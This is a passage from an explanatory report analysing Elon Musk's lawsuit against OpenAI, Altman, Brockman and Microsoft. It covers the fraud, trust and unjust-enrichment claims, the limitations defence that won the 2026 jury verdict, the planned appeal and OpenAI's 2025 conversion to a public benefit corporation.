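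Gonzalez Rogers answered that suspicion is not knowledge. Musk voiced his doubts, Altman and Brockman reassured him, and he went on paying. He testified that he agreed to continue once he "understood what the forward structure was" and that OpenAI's mission as an open-source nonprofit would go on. In California, a jury decides whether reliance was reasonable, except in the rare case where the facts allow only one answer.

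The payments are weaker evidence of reliance than this suggests. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations in August 2017, a month before the first assurances, and afterwards paid only the office rent. If the assurances had fully persuaded him, he would probably have resumed the larger donations. OpenAI also said it did not ask him for contributions after he left the board, so the rent payments may have continued only because nobody ended them. But Musk does have some support in his email of 31 January 2018, where he wrote that expanding OpenAI would require "a major increase in funds donated". This suggests he still saw it as a charity.

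OpenAI pointed out that Musk had given most of the money before the assurances. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the timing concerned damages or the filing deadline, not whether the statements could be fraudulent. She was right, but the timing would have made the claim much smaller. Musk paid between $10 million and $12.7 million of the $38 million after 20 September 2017, all of it in rent, and Altman and Brockman's assurances could not have induced the earlier payments.

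OpenAI's remaining argument was that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. This argument is stronger against the trust claim than against the fraud claim. If he had given money on the strict condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, it is odd that he registered a for-profit as its proposed successor. But a person who fails to get control of a company can still insist that his former partners not start one without him, and can still believe them when they say they won't.

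### What Brockman and Altman told the jury

Musk had dropped his fraud claims by the time Brockman testified on 4 May 2026, but his lawyers still made the notes central to their case. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reported that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to PBS, OpenAI's lawyers made the slightly narrower claim that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever.

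TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman said the line about stealing the nonprofit referred to whether to remove Musk from the board, which they never did. That fits only part of what he wrote, because his next sentence was about converting to a b-corp without Musk. He said he had written the notes for himself, in a style he called "chain of thought". That is a reasonable argument against treating each line as a settled plan, but people are often franker in writing they expect no one else to read.

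Brockman did worst on money. He agreed that he had put no cash into OpenAI's for-profit and that his stake was now worth close to $30 billion. He said $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not, Local News Matters reported. The exchange was probably more useful to Musk as evidence of enrichment than of deceit.

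Altman testified on 12 May that the 2017 dispute was about control. According to Bloomberg, he recalled the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control after his death, and Musk saying something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was "completely trustworthy". "I believe so," Altman said. He denied trying to "steal a charity" and said he found it hard "to even wrap my head around that framing", according to DW.

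### Unjust enrichment

The unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI survived because Musk's money had reached OpenAI, allegedly under an implied agreement that OpenAI then broke. This claim did not require Musk to prove that anyone had lied.

OpenAI had a stronger precedent than the January order suggests. In *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship* (2023), an unpublished decision, a California appeals court rejected a similar claim by a man who had donated his work on condition that a university keep its campus. Because he gave services, Gonzalez Rogers's distinction between services and money is a reason to set aside part of that ruling. But OpenAI noted that the *Coleman* court also found no authority for recovering the value of conditional donations to a nonprofit on this theory. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss the case. OpenAI was partly to blame, because it seemed to abandon the argument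 in its reply brief before reviving it at the hearing.

The same claim failed against Microsoft because Musk had given it nothing, and its gains came from its own deals with OpenAI.

### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft still had to face trial for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty owed by a trustee or someone in a similar role. In California, a company is liable for this if it knows that someone else's conduct is a breach and gives that person substantial help or encouragement. Microsoft contested only whether it had that knowledge. The law requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong, so a hunch "that something fishy was going on" is not enough. But a plaintiff may use circumstantial evidence that the defendant must have known, since few people write down that they are helping with a breach.

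Microsoft's help to OpenAI began in 2016 with cheap computing power. The large investments came after OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

| Date | Investment | Initial limit on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from 2025 |

These limits add up to $92 billion, which is also the return Microsoft targeted in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for one year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

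Musk's best document on what Microsoft knew was an email that Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent on 7 March 2018, according to GeekWire. Altman had told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture in AI hardware, and Scott wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email shows that a senior executive saw the possible conflict more than a year before Microsoft invested. But Scott was raising a question about a different venture and guessing at what the donors wanted. When Gonzalez Rogers listed the evidence of Microsoft's knowledge, she left out the sentence that begins "I wonder".

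In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the next month record a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". The notes are too fragmentary to show whether the executives were worried about a breach of duty or just about bad publicity from a famous critic.

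In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, intended partly to "remove" the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the use of a charity's assets to enrich insiders or investors, which OpenAI's certificate of incorporation prohibits. Microsoft therefore knew, before its largest investment, that OpenAI saw a legal risk in combining a charity with a business. The plans do not show that Microsoft knew of a breach, because companies often restructure to avoid one.

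Microsoft answered that no witness had testified that anyone told it about duties to Musk. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him, and in each investment contract OpenAI said that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not conclusively refute it, so a jury would have to weigh the two.

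Her ruling is defensible but generous to Musk. It was well known that OpenAI was a nonprofit and that Musk was a major donor. Musk alleged a narrower wrong, the breach of conditions that he had attached to his gifts but never written into an agreement. None of the documents she cited mentions such conditions. She partly avoided this problem by describing the duties as owed to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk", and Scott's email does at least concern the donors' expectations.

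Nadella testified on 11 May that Musk had never contacted him to say the investments violated any special terms, Quartz (2026) reported. This testimony helped Microsoft, but its value was limited because the 2020 notes record Nadella discussing Musk's objections. He also said that Microsoft's support for OpenAI had been commercial from the start, and that the company had expected promotional benefits from the early discounts.

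Musk's lawyers used an internal email from April 2022 to show how much Nadella thought was at stake. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had given Microsoft its start by using Microsoft's software in early personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook IBM. The email is good evidence of why Microsoft wanted a closer hold on OpenAI, but it does not show that Microsoft knew of any broken promise to a donor.

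## The filing deadline, the jury's verdict and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI won on the defence that Musk had sued too late, so the jury never decided what Brockman meant in his notes or what Microsoft knew. OpenAI had raised the same defence against two of Musk's claims in January and lost, because Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence on timing could go either way.

### Counting back from August 2024

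Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. In the January order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a three-year limitations period to his fraud claim and a two-year period to his unjust enrichment claim. The period for breach of charitable trust was three years, according to FindLaw. The cut-off was therefore August 2021 for the fraud and charitable trust claims, and August 2022 for unjust enrichment.

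Altman and Brockman gave their assurances in 2017 and 2018, OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk made his last payment in September 2020. All of this was too old to sue over unless he could use the discovery rule, under which the filing period starts only when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has reason to learn of it. The "has reason to" condition was a risk for Musk, because someone with enough warning that a statement was false has to look into it, and the period starts even if he doesn't.

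Musk said he discovered the wrong in 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. If that was right, all his claims were on time. If he knew or should have known before August 2021, they were all late. If he knew or should have known after that but before the later cut-off for unjust enrichment, only that claim was late.

At the January hearing, Musk's lawyers conceded that that claim rested on an implied agreement rather than fraud. This helped them keep it as a separate claim but shortened the filing period from three years to two.

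### What Musk knew about OpenAI LP

The for-profit subsidiary was called OpenAI LP. Altman sent Musk a draft of its terms on 31 August 2018, six months after Musk left the board, and Musk did not reply. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement describing a "capped-profit" company, whose investors and employees could earn only up to a limit. Musk did not reply to that either. But when the press covered the announcement on 11 March, he asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment that July.

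So Musk must have known before 2023 that OpenAI had a for-profit arm. He argued about how much of OpenAI it had taken over. Altman had told him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI's representative later testified that the cap on investors' returns was "north of $250 billion", and that the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached it. OpenAI had also moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, into the for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap. Musk called the cap "illusory" and said that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have seen how far it had gone.

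A charity may own a business that raises money for it, so a donor who hears about the business has no particular reason to think that the charity has handed over nearly everything it has. But OpenAI had made a good deal public. Its March 2019 announcement said that returns for its first investors were capped at 100 times what they put in, and that OpenAI LP employed most of its staff. Musk did not need the exact figures to start asking questions. People close to him were also receiving information about OpenAI's plans, and Zilis, who worked for him, sat on OpenAI's board.

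Musk's own public comments were probably worse for him. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he wrote that this "does seem like the opposite of open". He said he had attached two conditions to his donations, one of which was that OpenAI be open source, and he was already complaining that it wasn't eleven months before the August 2021 cut-off. He could still say he had not yet realized that the nonprofit condition was broken too, but that is hard to argue when he also thought Microsoft had "captured" the organization.

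In January OpenAI argued that Musk had discovered the alleged fraud in 2017, when he suspected he was being "swindled", or at the latest in 2019. In considering reliance, Gonzalez Rogers had already found that his testimony about 2017 did not settle whether he knew of any deception then. For 2019, she compared OpenAI's list of disclosures with Musk's list of omissions and concluded that they were "competing narratives". She quoted a federal appeals court's warning that a party trying to win on this point before trial has "an extremely difficult burden", because whoever finds the facts at trial should decide when a plaintiff had notice. Given that burden, she was right to leave the question for trial, even though OpenAI had stronger evidence for 2019.

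OpenAI challenged the trust claim only on standing and on whether Musk's gifts had a specific purpose. It did not argue that the claim was late, so the January order does not rule on lateness, the ground that finally defeated the claim. The omission did OpenAI little harm. The facts were largely the same as for the fraud claim and would presumably have led to the same ruling, and a defendant who leaves a defence out of a summary judgment motion can normally still use it at trial.

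### The trial and the verdict

The trial began with jury selection on 27 April. A jury of six women and three men heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. With the fraud claims dropped, the jurors considered the trust and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and the aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft.

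The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could reject its verdict. In federal civil cases, the constitutional right to a jury generally covers claims for ordinary damages, while judges have traditionally enforced trusts and ordered people to give up wrongful profits. By dropping fraud, Musk had probably given up the claim most likely to entitle him to a binding jury verdict. The judge said beforehand that she would probably follow the jury, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). She planned to decide remedies herself in a second stage.

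At trial, Musk dated his discovery of the breach slightly earlier, to late 2022, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Law360 ties this to the announcement of the $10 billion Microsoft deal, but that deal dates from January 2023. The difference did not affect the deadline, because both dates fall after August 2022.

Musk had also offered a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 social media posts as evidence that he'd had no reason to discover the transformation sooner. Gonzalez Rogers excluded them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She pointed out that Musk himself claimed to have reached his conclusion, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023.

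MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) reported that the verdict form had eight questions and put timing first. On 18 May the jurors answered "yes" to question 1, on whether the trust claim was too late, and to question 3, on whether the unjust enrichment claim was. The form then told them to skip the other questions, according to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was a year later than for the trust claim, so once the jurors had decided that Musk knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021, they had little left to discuss on unjust enrichment.

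The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 in the morning and had finished by 10:23, while the judge was holding a hearing on remedies (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted their unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

The jurors could reach a quick verdict without being careless, because the timing question required only a handful of emails and public posts that they had known about for weeks. They had also been able to put questions to witnesses during the trial. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told The American Lawyer (2026) that those questions showed close attention, though he had just won the case.

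The jurors had to find only that Musk knew or should have known enough for the filing period to begin, not that he actually knew of a breach. They did not say whether that happened in 2017, 2019 or 2020. FindLaw overstated the verdict in taking it to mean that the jury thought Musk knew OpenAI was "no longer a nonprofit", and the nonprofit has in fact existed throughout. The jurors did not decide whether his donations created a trust or whether OpenAI broke its terms. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim, so the jury never weighed Kevin Scott's email or the notes of Nadella's meeting.

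### The appeal and the claims left over

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters outside the court that the next step was an appeal. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and that he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf".

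Musk had only announced his appeal when some headlines, such as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), described it as already under way. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, which describes the case as of June 2026, lists it as dismissed and mentions no appeal.

The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, DW reported, because the date on which Musk should have discovered the breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. The advisory jury complicates an appeal a little. Its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's finding, not the jury's. Musk could object that she adopted the verdict within minutes, though she could respond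 that she had heard the same testimony as the jury.

Musk would have a better chance with a legal argument. Microsoft's $10 billion deal in January 2023 and the restructuring that OpenAI planned in 2024 both fell within the three-year limit. If each was a new breach of the trust with its own deadline, he may have sued too late over the events of 2019 but not over what came afterwards. OpenAI would naturally reply that these were later steps in a course he had known about since 2019. The California Supreme Court allows separate deadlines for some recurring wrongs, but it is far from clear that a gradual corporate transformation is one of them.

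The verdict left part of the lawsuit unresolved, although Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the jury had rejected "every claim". When Gonzalez Rogers issued the January order, phase two still held nine claims by Musk and xAI, seven of them under competition law, and two counterclaims by OpenAI. None of these was before the jury. They could affect the timing of an appeal, because a party normally has to wait until the trial court resolves every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them.

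### The injunction ruling and OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI was restructuring while the lawsuit went on. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), in which the nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. Musk had already asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped any conversion until the case was over.

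To get a preliminary injunction, Musk had to show that he would probably win, or at least that he had raised serious questions and that the other considerations strongly favoured him. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Gonzalez Rogers called his chances on the trust claim "a toss-up", which was not enough. She found the early emails "highly suggestive" of a commitment to the nonprofit, but there was no gift agreement, and there was evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit.

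The rest of her analysis was much less favorable to OpenAI. If there was a trust, she wrote, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and the balance of hardship would "certainly tip" towards Musk. She also agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when a nonprofit uses the public's money, meaning donations that earned tax deductions, to fund its conversion into a for-profit. So nearly everything depended on whether there was a trust, and she offered to try that question in the autumn of 2025.

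A few weeks earlier, on 10 February, a group of buyers led by Musk had offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers said she did not need to consider the bid, but noted that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm. He was arguing that no sum of money could make up for moving a charity's assets into private hands, which was hard to maintain when he had offered to buy those assets himself.

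On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, though it would still create a PBC. OpenAI said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The injunction ruling may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general probably mattered more, since they could sue over the charity's assets without having to prove standing. Toberoff said Musk's suit would continue.

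OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors hold the rest. A 26 per cent stake would not normally give control, so the terms that OpenAI settled with the attorneys general matter more than the percentage:

- The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
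- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- OpenAI committed to staying in California.

Delaware's attorney general gave OpenAI a letter of non-objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with it. The jury heard almost nothing about either document. In Pretrial Order No. 2, Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses mention that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not what the offices decided. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the outcome. The California memorandum also provided that it had "no impact on any other case". That seems right in substance too, since an attorney general could reasonably accept the 2025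 structure as good enough for the public without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk in 2019.

### What Musk wanted the court to undo

OpenAI had completed its conversion eleven weeks before the January order, so Musk could no longer ask the judge to prevent it. He instead asked her to dismantle the for-profit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up the profits they had made from the alleged breach.

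Reports of the amount differ. Michigan Public reported up to $150 billion, The Decoder up to $134 billion and Tom's Hardware around $130 billion, while the Washington Examiner wrote of "hundreds of billions". The $134 billion figure has the clearest origin, as the top of a range starting at about $79 billion that Musk's lawyers filed in January 2026. The $150 billion figure may reflect OpenAI's higher valuation by the spring.

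All these figures are far larger than the $38 million Musk donated because they were calculated as if his donations were an early stake in a start-up. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk. Wazzan based this on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and what he contributed besides money. The xAI stake is a strange guide to what he did for a different organization years earlier. Gonzalez Rogers let Wazzan testify but stressed that she was not deciding whether he was right.

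In April 2026 Musk asked that any money go to OpenAI's charity and not to him. This fitted a trust claim much better, since enforcing a charitable trust is meant to return property to the charity. It also made it harder to say that he was suing to get rich, though xAI would still have gained from a rival losing its leaders and perhaps its corporate structure. The foundation would have gained less than the full sum paid, because it owns about 26% of the PBC and its shares would have lost roughly 26 cents in value for each dollar the company paid.

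The January order kept all of these remedies possible but did not make them likely. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had been willing to consider briefly freezing OpenAI's structure before a quick trial. Undoing a finished conversion would have been far more disruptive because Microsoft and other investors already held shares, and she might well have preferred to award money. But nobody could rule out a reversal, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. It was valued at $852 billion and heading for one of the largest stock-market launches in history, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

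The verdict removed that threat unless Musk wins on appeal. OpenAI kept its PBC, Altman and Brockman kept their posts, and plans for a public share sale stayed on track, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The company is still bound by its commitments to the two attorneys general, who can enforce them without a donor's lawsuit.
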